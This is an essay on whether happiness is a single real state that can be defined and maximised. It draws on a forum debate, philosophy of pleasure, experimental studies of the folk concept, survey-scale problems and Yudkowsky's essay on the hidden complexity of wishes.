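# Whether happiness is a real state that can be aimed at and put into words

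## The proposal to aim at happiness, and what it assumes

The English word "happiness" means both feeling good and having a life that goes well. Utilitarian philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that people and governments should bring about as much of it as they can. Even before moral questions arise, this proposal faces a difficulty, because no definition of happiness is generally accepted and it is unclear whether anyone can pursue a thing effectively without first saying what it is. Some people think this is possible because they regard happiness as a real state of the brain, which people easily recognise in themselves and scientists can study and increase. Others reply that the word covers several things, and that a determined effort to increase one of them could damage the rest.

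Both positions appear in an online conversation of 7 April 2022, which Johannes Mayer later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mayer defended the aim of maximising positive experience and minimising negative experience, which the speakers shorten to MPMN. His opponent appears under the name Jason. The two mostly avoid the word "happiness" and instead discuss what philosophers call hedonic tone, and psychologists more often call valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A warm bath usually has positive hedonic tone, and a toothache usually has negative hedonic tone.

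Johannes holds that anyone can tell good experiences from bad ones by looking at their own, though he admits that no rigorous definition exists yet. He does not think this matters much, because people already predict feelings well without a definition. They know how someone would feel if they lost a hand, noticed a stranger following them down a dark alley, or were making steady progress on work they thought important. Jason doubts that experiences are good or bad in themselves. He also warns that people who optimise under false assumptions tend to "end up in a bad place", or to return to where they started after causing a lot of trouble.

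To optimise is to search the available options for the one that scores highest on some measure. The measure is often a proxy, something people can observe and pursue in place of what they really want. For example, a school that wants educated children might pay its teachers by test marks. Marks follow learning fairly well until the teachers begin to drill their pupils for the test. Anyone who sets out to increase happiness will probably need a proxy too, perhaps answers to a questionnaire or activity in some part of the brain.

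In the conversation, Johannes says that people can combine values however they like, and jokingly gives the example of pursuing MPMN unless somebody is holding a banana, and then doing nothing. Jason answers that anyone who follows this rule is no longer optimising for MPMN. The rule and MPMN lead to the same action whenever nobody is holding a banana, so someone who checked only those situations would find no difference between them. The "fragility of value" is the claim that a small error in stating what is valuable can lose most of the value when the target is strongly pursued.

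Johannes takes his proposal far enough to say he cannot see what would be wrong with painlessly replacing all humans with happier beings. He adds that this is not a fixed goal of his, and that a large part of him prefers a world where people change only if they want to. Jason says that he values coexistence and that no argument could settle their disagreement. Near the end, Johannes allows that a better understanding of consciousness might make MPMN look childish, like a child who could have anything in the world asking for cotton candy.

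### The argument in steps

Johannes never lays out his case formally. A fuller version, with the word "happiness" put back, goes like this:

1. People apply the word "happy" reliably, to themselves and to others, although they cannot define it.
2. The best explanation is that the people they call happy have an inner state in common.
3. That state has a physical basis in the brain.
4. If a state has a physical basis in the brain, scientists can in principle locate it and increase it.
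5. So people can make happiness a target before anyone has defined it.

The philosopher David Pearce defends a strong version in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto on his website HedWeb for abolishing suffering through genetic engineering and drugs. He describes value itself as a "biologically maximisable" mode of experience. A particular kind of molecular architecture in the brain produces it, he says, and biotechnology could extend it. His proposal rests on his view that people who seem to want very different things are mostly pursuing one "mesolimbic core state" under different descriptions (the mesolimbic system is a dopamine pathway from the midbrain that plays a large part in reward). He offers this as a rule of thumb with exceptions.

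Pearce responds to the lack of a definition by drawing a comparison with the colour red. A person can see red in a dream, or in the dark when someone stimulates the right patch of cortex, so on his view the experience of redness is a state of the brain. It is real and has a name, but no description conveys what it is like. He thinks the same is true of valuable experience, and that vague concepts with fuzzy boundaries "complicate but do not change the issue". He calls it "untenably simplistic" to identify value with happiness, and claims only that people find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to. The five steps also leave open whether pleasure is the only good.

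There is good evidence that people use the word "happiness" reliably in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) quotes Charles Darwin's report of a child, not yet four, who explained "good spirits" as "laughing, talking, and kissing". Darwin thought this practical definition hard to improve on, and he believed that people everywhere show good spirits in the same way and easily recognise them. Its companion page, *Notes to Pleasure*, describes the basic distinction between feeling good and feeling bad as very well supported and almost universally recognised.

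The agreement breaks down in more complicated cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes the psychological sense of the word, a state of mind, from the well-being sense, which is whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want might say Genghis Khan had a happy life. Someone who thinks an evil life is impoverished would deny it, even if the two agreed about how he felt. Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) puts the psychological sense at about two thirds of uses and the well-being sense at one third.

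Speakers also disagree about what happiness is within the psychological sense. The encyclopedia entry describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from fits of crying in the occasional quiet moment. She may count as happy if happiness is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, but not if it is a person's emotional condition as a whole. On a third account, happiness is life satisfaction, a person's favourable judgement of their own life, so an artist who suffers a great deal but wholeheartedly affirms her life is happy. The entry concludes that happiness is a "mongrel concept" and that people often have no clear idea what they are referring to. The reliable usage that the argument starts from therefore concerns only whether a person feels good at the moment, which is narrower than happiness.

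The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that the word "happiness" names the same state across its different uses, in an interview with Joan Duncan Oliver for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* shortly before his book *Stumbling on Happiness* came out in 2006. He said that the happiness of helping an old lady across the street and the happiness of eating a banana cream pie are "the same emotion". Very different experiences should have very different signatures in the brain, he argued, and he thought these did not. He said that sending a birthday present seems to activate the same midbrain dopamine structures as an orgasm or cocaine.

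This is weaker support than it sounds. A brain scanner averages over very large numbers of neurons, so two distinct states can show up as activity in one area, and Gilbert himself claimed only that the experiences share "a basic feeling". People can also agree on how to use a word without sharing a feeling. A small child may apply it mainly by looking for smiles and laughter, and adults might group pleasant experiences together only because they like them all. According to the encyclopedia's entry on pleasure, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a constant feeling in his own pleasures and did not find one. But introspection is a poor way to settle the question, and Ivar Labukt's *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure* (2012) finds no clear evidence, introspective or scientific, that pleasures lack a shared quality. It is reasonable to hypothesize that one common state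 exists, but the way people now use the word cannot establish that it does.

The least disputed step in the argument is that happiness has some physical basis, at least among people who think the mind depends on the brain. A World Economic Forum essay (2019) comes closest to rejecting it, claiming that positive and negative affect reside in the brain but that sustained happiness is a human construct with no biological basis. This is hard to accept literally, since a long-lasting mood must depend on the brain as much as a short one does. But life satisfaction may be like a person's belief that the rent is due on Friday, which has a physical basis, though not one we would expect to find in a single brain region or in the same pattern of firing in every tenant. The argument needs a physical basis compact enough, and similar enough between people, for a scientist to find it and act on it. Momentary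 pleasure is a much better candidate for this than satisfaction with one's life.

To locate happiness in the brain, a researcher has to compare brains during happy and unhappy experiences, which requires first sorting the experiences, usually by asking people. Pearce accepts this, and says that biology can explain action only by correlating kinds of physiological function with kinds of subjective experience. Any confusion in the everyday word "happiness" therefore carries over into the research. A scientist who sorts people by life satisfaction and one who sorts them by present mood may each find something real but different in the brain and call it happiness.

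### Three questions that can have different answers

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from treating three questions as one: whether there is a single state of happiness, whether anyone can increase it, and whether anyone can say in words what it is.

Pearce's comparison with redness implies that happiness is a single state and can be increased, but that words cannot convey what it is like. He thinks an ideal science could still specify its exact texture mathematically. Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, hoped for a specification of this kind in a 2015 essay, which the forum post *How understanding valence could help make future AIs* excerpts. He argued that an exact information-theoretic definition of pleasure could directly simplify the problem of what an advanced AI should maximise. One commenter asked whether his ten reasons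 all amounted to the idea that if people could explain happiness to a machine, the machine could make more of it. A follow-up comment accepted this for five of the ten. Johnson's definition would come at the end of the research, so it cannot help someone who needs a target now.

In the conversation, Jason proposes a different model, in which the brain keeps a ranking of experiences and "positive" means the upper half of that ranking. Happiness would then be a single thing that can be defined in a sentence, but nobody could raise it permanently. If a person ranks five experiences from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best), the average rank is 3. If five far better experiences replace them, the average is still 3, and for *n* experiences it is always (*n* + 1)/2. New pleasures might outrank remembered miseries for a time, but the gain would disappear as the old memories dropped out of the ranking.

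Jason cites in support the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. The treadmill fits his model, but it fits at least one other equally well. Feeling might have an absolute level that the brain regulates, as the body regulates its temperature. Altering the regulator could then raise happiness permanently, and Pearce proposes reprogramming the treadmill genetically to do this. Johannes accepts that the ranking might be useful for thinking about humans but sees no reason why it should hold for every possible being.

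"Upwards" also needs care. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) compares a future full of utilitronium, matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible, with one full of minds whose experience varies between good and extremely good. It argues against constant maximum reward for a thinking being on the grounds that intelligence depends on sensitivity to differences and a uniform reward carries no information. Jason could agree that the differences have to remain, but he would deny that the whole range can move up while they do. Nobody can settle that disagreement without knowing whether hedonic tone has an absolute scale.

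Happiness could also be several states and still be easy to define and increase. According to the encyclopedia's entry on happiness, researchers commonly use a measure called subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular areas of life, and positive and negative affect. This definition is clear enough to use in a questionnaire, and a government can raise the total by improving any component. But the definition doesn't include weights for the components, so the government has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another.

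### Four senses of "natural attractor"

People who believe in a single state sometimes describe happiness as a natural attractor. In mathematics an attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a changing system moves from many starting points and to which it returns after a small disturbance. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone drops it. Applied to happiness, the phrase can mean any of the following:

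- A state the brain settles into: a man's mood sinks when he loses his job and drifts back to its usual level over the next few months, though he does nothing to lift it.
- A state the brain works to reach: a woman crosses town in the rain because she expects to enjoy her friend's company.
- A category that different learners converge on: children in different families, who hear different examples, all come to group sweets, hugs and play together.
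- A feature that different kinds of mind would evolve: octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor had at most a very simple brain, might both have come to feel good when they eat and bad when they are hurt.

Settling and striving are easy to confuse because both end in the same place. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define optimisation would include any system that slides into an attractor, however simple, and calls such cases "boring optimization". An obstacle usually shows the difference, since a ridge in the bowl stops the marble, while the woman whose bus doesn't come looks for a taxi. This matters for anyone who wants to raise happiness, because a brain that merely settles at its usual level will also come back down to it after a success.

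Learners' agreement about which cases count as happiness is evidence about the category, but what those cases have in common may be something other than a brain state. Children have similar bodies and faces, and the adults around them smile at much the same moments. A machine without that background might draw the boundary elsewhere. This is a difficulty for proposals to have machines learn from examples what human happiness looks like, such as the one by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard.

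Grinde (2012), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Happiness and Mental Health*, offers a possible mechanism for the evolutionary sense. In his model, the main purpose of a nervous system is to steer an animal towards what helps it survive and reproduce and away from what harms it. Reflexes originally did this, and the human brain has a system of positive and negative affect for it. This gives some reason to expect both kinds of feeling in other evolved minds, but the need to approach and avoid things does not guarantee feeling, since reflexes once met that need without it. The account also gives no reason to expect more happiness than misery, because an animal that felt good whatever it did would get no guidance from the feeling. Minds that people design need not follow this pattern. Johannes is confident that good and bad are plain from one's own case, but he thinks it possible to build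 beings that have experiences and find none of them good or bad.

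## Defining happiness in words

Anyone who wants to aim at happiness could start by choosing a definition. Philosophers have proposed four main kinds, which give different answers about whether even fairly ordinary people are happy. Imagine Marta, a sixty-eight-year-old cello teacher. She has arthritis in her hands, and for about ten of her sixteen waking hours the pain outweighs anything she is enjoying. Still, she is calm, absorbed in her pupils and seldom low or anxious. She rates her satisfaction with her life at three out of ten, because she meant to be a soloist and never became one. She has close friends, and her pupils play well.

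### Four definitions

Hedonists define happiness as a balance of pleasure over pain. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, quotes John Stuart Mill's version, "pleasure, and the absence of pain", and explains that Jeremy Bentham proposed to measure pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration. If Marta's ten bad hours average −2 on a scale of hedonic tone and her six good hours average +3, her total for the day is (10 × −2) + (6 × 3) = −2. A hedonist would call her unhappy, but would call her happy if a slightly better painkiller raised the total above zero.

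Hedonism is most convincing about severe pain. Sumner's example is trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder that causes sudden bursts of agony without any detectable injury. He thinks only someone heavily committed to a theory could deny that this pain in itself makes a life worse. Pleasure is a harder case for hedonists. *The Good in Happiness*, by Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, recounts a passage in Plato's *Gorgias* where Socrates asks whether a man could become happy by continually scratching an itch. A hedonist has to say yes, as long as the scratching stays pleasant.

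Sumner also remembers how his leg muscles hurt after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without the pain. He concludes that how much a pain hurts is different from how much it matters to the person. Hedonists can allow for this by counting whatever a person enjoys as pleasure, but then they also need a theory of what makes an experience pleasant.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such proposal, which includes joy (as opposed to sadness), absorption and vitality, and states such as tranquillity and confidence. On this view Marta is happy, but the man with the itch doesn't qualify, because scratching leaves his mood much the same. The definition also makes happiness roughly the opposite of depression, which is how many people think of it.

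But this view has the strange result that ten hours a day of pain in Marta's hands would not count against her happiness as long as she stayed calm, because physical pain is not an emotion. Haybron could answer that so much pain nearly always wears people down. That is probably true, but it only makes pain a common cause of unhappiness, and someone like Marta, who bears it well, would still be fully happy. Philosophers who hold this view also disagree about whether happiness includes a person's tendency to fall into certain moods, so they may disagree about whether a man is happy if he feels fine today but would despair at the first piece of bad news.

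Sumner proposed in 1992 that happiness is the condition of being satisfied or fulfilled by the circumstances of one's life. By this standard Marta is unhappy, because she judges that her life falls short of her own priorities. The great attraction of the view is that it leaves the judgement to her. It can also account for the shape of a life, since people often care about whether things end well and not only about how many good days they have had.

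However, it is unclear how firm such judgements are. The Stanford entry points out that people have to decide how good a life must be to count as good enough, and that their values may not settle the question. Someone might reasonably be satisfied with a two out of ten or insist on a nine. The entry's example is a cancer patient who becomes more satisfied after his diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude and fortitude, though he believes he is worse off. Marta might sincerely answer seven on the day after a young friend's funeral and three after a former classmate's concert, even if nothing about her career or her hands had changed.

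The fourth definition is the well-being sense of the word. An example from the philosopher Richard Kraut, which Phillips and colleagues also retell, shows its appeal. A man wants his friends' love and admiration above all else. They trick him into believing he has it, and he feels great pleasure and satisfaction, but Kraut denies that he is happy. Kraut's judgment is hard to explain with a psychological definition, because nothing is wrong with the man's state of mind.

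Applying this definition to Marta requires a theory of what makes a life go well. She is doing well if a good life consists of goods such as friendship, skill and usefulness to others, but if it consists of getting what one wants, her life goes worse because her largest ambition failed. Sumner adds that a desire can come true without the person knowing, which is another problem for desire theories. If critics discovered Marta's old recordings after her death and declared her a great soloist, a simple desire theory would imply that her life had gone better, though she experienced none of it. He therefore thinks that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experience, directly or indirectly.

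Marta is unhappy on two of the definitions and happy on one, and the fourth can't be applied without a theory of value. Combining all four would bring back the problem of choosing weights. The Stanford entry suggests choosing a definition by asking why people care about happiness. This is sensible, but it probably leads different people to different definitions. For example, a pain clinic has good reason to count Marta's hours, and a psychiatrist has good reason to ask about her mood.

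### Whether bad people can be happy

Philosophers usually test definitions against their own sense of what a word means. Since about 2009 some have also surveyed larger numbers of people, and the results challenge the view that happiness is purely a state of mind. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe told people about a woman called Maria, who enjoys her days and would not rather be doing anything else. In one version she is caring, with a good family life and meaningful friendships. In the other she has no real friends and no goals beyond parties and social status. People were much more willing to call the caring Maria happy. Phillips and his co-authors later put the difference between the averages for the two versions at 1.6 standard deviations (d = 1.6), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

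Two other groups read about a Maria who feels terrible all the time and regards her life as a failure, and were asked whether she was unhappy. This time, the life she led made no significant difference to their answers. Phillips and colleagues concluded that "unhappy" describes only a state of mind, whereas "happy" also involves a judgement about the life. The result also counts against the idea that a life can be happy merely because it contains the right things, since people called Maria unhappy even when she had family and friends.

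One objection is that readers may assume shallow people secretly feel worse. The researchers thought the second result answered this, because those readers should also have called the shallow Maria more unhappy. That doesn't necessarily follow, because readers may already rate a woman who feels terrible all the time as unhappy as the scale allows, so her way of life couldn't raise the rating.

An earlier experiment by Phillips and colleagues shows why the worry matters. They asked 182 students to rate the happiness of Richard, a doctor who finds his work fulfilling but is often upset by it. Students who read that he worked in a Red Cross hospital gave an average of 4.63 out of 7, and those who read that he worked in a Nazi death camp gave 3.54. Few people can imagine feeling fulfilled by work in a death camp, so readers may have doubted that he felt the same there as in the hospital.

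In a second study, the researchers gave 71 students the same story and compared their responses by their moral views. The story was about Bruce, a gay man from a religious family who occasionally feels guilty about his relationship but does not want to change his life. Students who thought his lifestyle immoral rated him less happy than the other students did (3.83 against 5.02), but not significantly more distressed. From these and other studies, Phillips and his co-authors suggested that ordinary happiness consists in having positive states of mind when one ought to have them. The Bruce study found only a correlation, though, and students who disapprove of gay relationships may also have different ideas about what such relationships are like.

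*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) reports the most thorough experiments. In the first of its five studies, participants read about a nurse, a janitor or an uncle who had many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones and high satisfaction with life. The character was either good or bad. The nurse, for example, either gave sick children vitamins or poisoned them. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the character felt good, rarely felt bad or was satisfied. Among 269 people who each read one story, the good characters scored 6.34 out of 7 for happiness and the bad ones 5.44 (d = 0.66). Another 184 people read both versions side by side, and the gap hardly changed (6.48 against 5.63, d = 0.55). The 129 people recruited for their expertise in happiness showed the same pattern as everyone else.

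Phillips and colleagues went on to rule out some simple explanations. One was that people regard happiness as a reward and don't like giving it to villains. The researchers showed some participants a short lecture on real studies that linked happiness to selfishness, discrimination and poor health. These participants came to value happiness less, but the moral effect was as strong as among people who had watched a favourable lecture. In another study, 201 participants rated a white supremacist terrorist as slightly *happier* than a shallow liar who used others to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23). Dislike alone cannot explain this result, and the researchers speculated that the terrorist's life might seem to have more meaning.

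They also compared two statements about the same characters. Among 203 people, the good characters scored higher than the bad ones on "is happy" (6.59 against 5.87) but not on "feels good" (6.60 against 6.57). In the final study, 400 people read about characters whose lives were good or bad in moral ways, such as caring for sick children or harming them, or in other ways, such as being rich or poor. Some also learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied:

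| What differed between the lives | Rating when readers knew nothing about feelings (good life, bad life) | Rating when readers knew the character felt good (good life, bad life) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.65, 2.20 | 6.29, 4.93 |
| Wealth, job and surroundings | 5.76, 2.57 | 6.49, 6.20 |

Readers seem to have treated poverty mainly as a clue about feelings. Once they knew what the feelings were, they nearly stopped using it, but they still took immorality into account. Wealth and surroundings may still have had a small effect. The gap they left (d = 0.32) was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as a moral effect that the researchers treated as real in another study with a bigger sample. The moral gap in the table was about three times as large (d = 0.94).

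Phillips and colleagues suggested that happiness may be a "dual character" concept, with two standards for applying it. In their example, a physics professor who runs experiments but has no interest in the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people also tend to say she is not truly one. They did not think psychologists should change their definitions to match ordinary speech, any more than economists should redefine "preference" because the public uses it differently.

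Haybron and the philosopher Markus Kneer then reanalysed the individual answers of people who had read both stories in the first study, in a draft titled *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023). Of these people, 67 per cent had rated the good and bad characters equally happy, so a minority had produced the whole difference in the averages. About 80 per cent gave the same rating to the good nurse and the nurse who poisons children, but only half did so for the uncle who reads to his niece and the uncle who rapes her. In their written explanations, some people who rated the bad uncle lower said he had a sick mind or was fighting inner demons.

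Kneer and Haybron therefore needed wrongdoers who could believably be at ease. They thought people find it easier to live with their own cruelty when it is directed at outsiders and their society approves. They invented Simon, a cheerful slave owner in the American South of the early 1800s who sleeps well, and Bernard, an equally cheerful doctor. They also used two men from a thirteenth-century tribe, one of whom tortures captives. Of 164 participants, about four in five rated the good and bad men equally happy, and the average difference in ratings was small (d = 0.35). When asked directly, about four in five also said that by calling someone happy they meant only that the person had a positive state of mind.

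Kneer and Haybron found much the same in a later study of 283 people, which added a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* reports that the effect of bad character was 0.36 for "is happy" and 0.43 for "is doing well", but 1.02 for "leads a good life". Participants rated the bad men as much less moral, so they had not simply excused them by the standards of the men's time. Most accepted that a slave owner could be happy but denied that his life was as good as the doctor's.

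The remaining dispute is about the uncle. Kneer and Haybron think that readers refuse to believe he is mentally well, even when the story describes him that way. The "feels good" result seems to contradict this, because readers there agreed that bad characters felt as good as virtuous ones. But a reader can believe that a man feels good most of the time and still suspect that something is badly wrong with him underneath. On Haybron's definition, such a man might not be happy, and we could explain why without a moral standard.

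These experiments support a purely psychological definition fairly well as an account of what most English speakers mean by "is happy". A minority, perhaps a fifth to a third depending on the stories, mean something more, so raising happiness in the psychological sense would give them less than they mean by the word. *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, a blog post about several years of informal surveys, reports that "happy" is mainly psychological in ordinary use, while "happy life" is closer to well-being. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that even "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on a person's psychological condition than on external circumstances.

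### Other languages and older meanings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people answering in English, and the meaning of "happiness" in English has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word comes from "good hap", meaning good fortune, and its equivalents in other languages often have similar roots. Writers mostly used it to mean well-being until at least the early modern period. When Thomas Jefferson wrote of "the pursuit of happiness", he probably meant a good life rather than a pleasant state of mind.

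*Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (Oishi et al., 2013) compared dictionary definitions of happiness from thirty nations. Most of them included good luck or favourable circumstances. In American English, definitions based on inner feeling had replaced that older meaning. Dictionaries are imperfect evidence of how people talk, but lexicographers' habits are unlikely to explain such a large change.

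In *'Happiness' in Cross-Linguistic and Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2004), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that even words that look like direct translations of each other differ in strength. She contrasts the English "happy", which people use for quite mild contentment, with words such as the French *heureux* and the German *glücklich*, which she thinks describe something rarer and more intense. If she is right, a French person and an English person who feel exactly the same may give different answers when asked whether they are happy. The phrase "good life" may be even harder to translate. Kneer and Haybron note her argument that many languages have no counterpart for it.

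Someone can accept this history and still believe that happiness is a single state. People felt good before English had a word for it, and Germans, who use *Glück* for both luck and happiness, can surely tell the two apart. But the history weakens the idea that every language has a name for the same inner state. A medieval speaker who called a man happy because his harvest was good was talking about the harvest rather than the man's state of mind.

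### Survey questions as definitions

Governments and researchers use a questionnaire because they cannot wait for these disputes to end. According to the Happier Lives Institute, the most common question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". In practice, the question works as a definition. A government that tries to raise the average answer is pursuing life satisfaction, even if its ministers call it happiness. Marta counts as a three by this measure, but she might have said eight if the interviewer had asked how she was feeling just then. The institute complains that researchers often call life satisfaction "happiness", though the word ordinarily refers to feelings.

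Averaging answers also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) attacked this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Someone who answers 8 feels better than someone with the same standards who answers 7, but we can't tell by how much. Researchers could therefore stretch the scale in any way that keeps the answers in order, and the data alone would not show that they were wrong.

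Suppose three people in one village all answer 6, and three people in another answer 2, 5 and 10. The first village has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7. Now suppose each step up the scale stands for a larger gain in happiness than the one before, so that a person's real happiness is the square of their answer. The first village then averages 36, and the second averages (4 + 25 + 100) ÷ 3 = 43. The second village now has the higher average, although everyone's answers are the same and anyone who was happier than a neighbour still is.

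No stretch could reverse the ranking if the first village were at least as happy at every level, from its most miserable person to its most cheerful. Bond and Lang replied that surveys rarely establish this. Many offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who give the same answer may differ a great deal. If happiness in two groups follows bell curves of different widths, the group with the wider curve will always have more people at both extremes. Either group can then be put ahead by choosing a suitable stretch. The two economists showed that such stretches could reverse several well-known findings.

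One reply is to compare medians. The middle person in the first village is at 6 and the middle person in the second is at 5, and the first village stays ahead if both numbers are squared or rescaled in any other way that preserves their order. But a policy could make the most miserable third of a population much worse off without changing the median, so comparing medians doesn't help someone who wants to increase total happiness.

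Another reply is that people probably treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, found that people who gave lower scores to a part of their lives, such as a job, a partner or a home, were more likely to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the scores contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise in exact proportion to unhappiness.

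People may also change what they mean by a number over time. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used surveys in which people rated both their current and past lives. If a woman says 7 every year but also says that her life has improved, she probably means a better life by 7 than she used to. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik concluded that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, though their average answers were fairly flat. The correction depends on people remembering their earlier lives accurately, but they may underrate the past because they like to think they have made progress.

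### What a literal description leaves out

Even an exact definition of happiness with a reliable scale might not give people what they wanted when they asked for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, made a more general version of this argument in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a small device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and does not try to work out what its user means.

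In the essay, a user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user shows the Pump her photograph and asks for her body to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, which throws her far from the building as requested but kills her. The user could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. Each new condition excludes one bad outcome and leaves many others. Yudkowsky thinks the list of conditions has no convenient end, because even a wish this simple depends on most of the other things the person making it cares about.

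Wishes for Marta's happiness fail in a similar way. A device that maximised her balance of pleasure might keep her permanently drugged, and one that maximised her satisfaction could erase her memory of wanting to be a soloist. One that only had to improve her mood could leave her hands as they are. Marta would be happy by the definition used in each case, but most people who wished her well would be appalled.

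Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 because he thought people were misusing it as evidence that he had expected machines to find human values hard to understand. His point concerns algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of something. He wrote that the essay isn't about understanding and that the Pump is not an artificial intelligence. Even if a language model could predict very well what Marta would say about each possible outcome, an adequate statement of her wishes would be just as long. That length matters to Yudkowsky because it measures how much would have to be right in a powerful machine's goals.

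Someone who believes in a single state of happiness could reply that the essay is about everything people want, of which hedonic tone is only one part. One part might have a short description even if the whole does not. The essay does not rule this out, and its own example shows a way to avoid a long description. The user identifies the mother to the Pump with a photograph instead of describing her face, although the photograph doesn't specify that she should come out alive.

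## Pointing to happiness instead of defining it

The photograph in Yudkowsky's story picks out the user's mother because she is one particular woman, no matter how badly anyone might describe her face. Words for kinds of things can work similarly. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered in the late eighteenth century that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. A Roman who asked for water could not have defined it chemically, but he meant the same substance we do.

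In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how speakers can use a word like "water" without knowing the underlying nature of what it refers to. On their account, speakers start with samples, such as the liquid in rivers and rain, and use the word for whatever has the same underlying nature as most of those samples. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a completely different chemical make-up. He thought a visitor from Earth who called it water would be wrong, even in 1750, when nobody could have detected the mistake.

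Someone who wants to increase happiness could try the same method. Pleasure is the best place to start, because people agree most about whether somebody feels good at a given moment. She could say that by pleasure she means whatever state she is in when she gets into a hot bath or a friend laughs at her joke, and leave scientists to find out what that state is.

The method works only if the samples share an underlying nature. If the rivers of Europe had held one liquid and the rivers of Asia another, pointing at rivers would not have given the word "water" a single meaning. A few bad samples do no harm, since the word refers to what most of them have in common. But samples usually have several things in common, and the speaker has to show which one she means. Water and olive oil are both liquids, so it helps to point at the oil and say it doesn't count. Someone who points to a hot bath and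 a friend's laughter should likewise add that a toothache and staring at a blank wall don't count.

Pleasure is harder to point to than water, because two people can look at the same glass of water but not at the same feeling. A mother who says "Isn't that nice?" to a child with an ice cream is pointing, at most, at the ice cream and the child's face. Something can also seem to be water without being water, like the liquid on Putnam's planet, whereas Kripke argued that anything that feels like pain is pain. If the same is true of pleasure, scientists might discover what produces it, but they could not tell a woman enjoying her bath that her state merely feels like pleasure.

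### What a cold drink and a tragedy have in common

The main reason to doubt that pleasures share a nature is that they seem so different. Antonin Broi's *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure* quotes Derek Parfit, who compared the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that a son or daughter is happy. Parfit denied that these have any distinctive quality in common. Fred Feldman made the same point with a man on a beach who enjoys two different kinds of sensation, the smell of the salty air and the warmth all over his body.

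Broi describes what philosophers call the heterogeneity problem as a conflict between two intuitions. It seems that pleasures must have something in common, because people can so easily tell whether an experience is pleasant. Yet many people who examine their own pleasures find nothing common to all of them.

Felt-quality theorists hold that the common factor is in the feeling. Daniel Pallies's *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* defines their view minimally as the claim that there is a set *Q* of ways of feeling, and an experience is a pleasure if and only if it feels one of those ways. So if Pallies enjoyed his bite of chocolate, anyone whose experience feels exactly like his is also having a pleasure. The definition leaves open what the members of *Q* have in common. If *Q* had only one member, all pleasures would feel exactly alike. Pallies thinks G. E. Moore may have believed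 this, but no contemporary philosopher does.

In Ben Bramble's version, every pleasant experience contains the same distinctive feeling, mixed with much else. He suggests that people fail to notice it because it comes in tiny amounts, each almost imperceptible on its own, scattered throughout the experience. Sunbathing and drinking a cold beer on a hot day would then be alike in containing many of these tiny amounts.

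Other felt-quality theorists think that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary. Shelly Kagan compares it to loudness. A violin and a pneumatic drill share no particular sound, but each has a volume, and a listener can say which is louder. Similarly, listening to music and quenching a thirst might lie at different points on one scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant, even if they have no ingredient in common. Roger Crisp prefers to compare it to colour. Red things and blue things are all coloured, but they don't share an extra colour besides their red or blue.

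Kagan's comparison considerably weakens Parfit's list, because nobody expects loud things to sound alike in other respects. Whether Kagan or Bramble is right also affects what a person could aim at. If pleasure is a separate feeling, someone might be able to have it and no other feeling, but this is impossible if pleasure resembles loudness, since there can be no volume without a sound.

### Liking as the common factor

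Attitude theorists think pleasant experiences are alike in how people respond to them. On this view, a hot bath and a good novel are both pleasant because the person having the experience likes it or wants it. The word "weed" works in a similar way. Nettles and dandelions are weeds because gardeners don't want them, not because of anything in the plants themselves.

In Chris Heathwood's version, which is the most exact, a sensation is pleasant at a given time if the person wants that very sensation at that time and for its own sake. A patient who welcomes the sting of antiseptic only as a sign that it is working doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a woman who looked forward to a party for weeks but wishes she were at home once she gets there.

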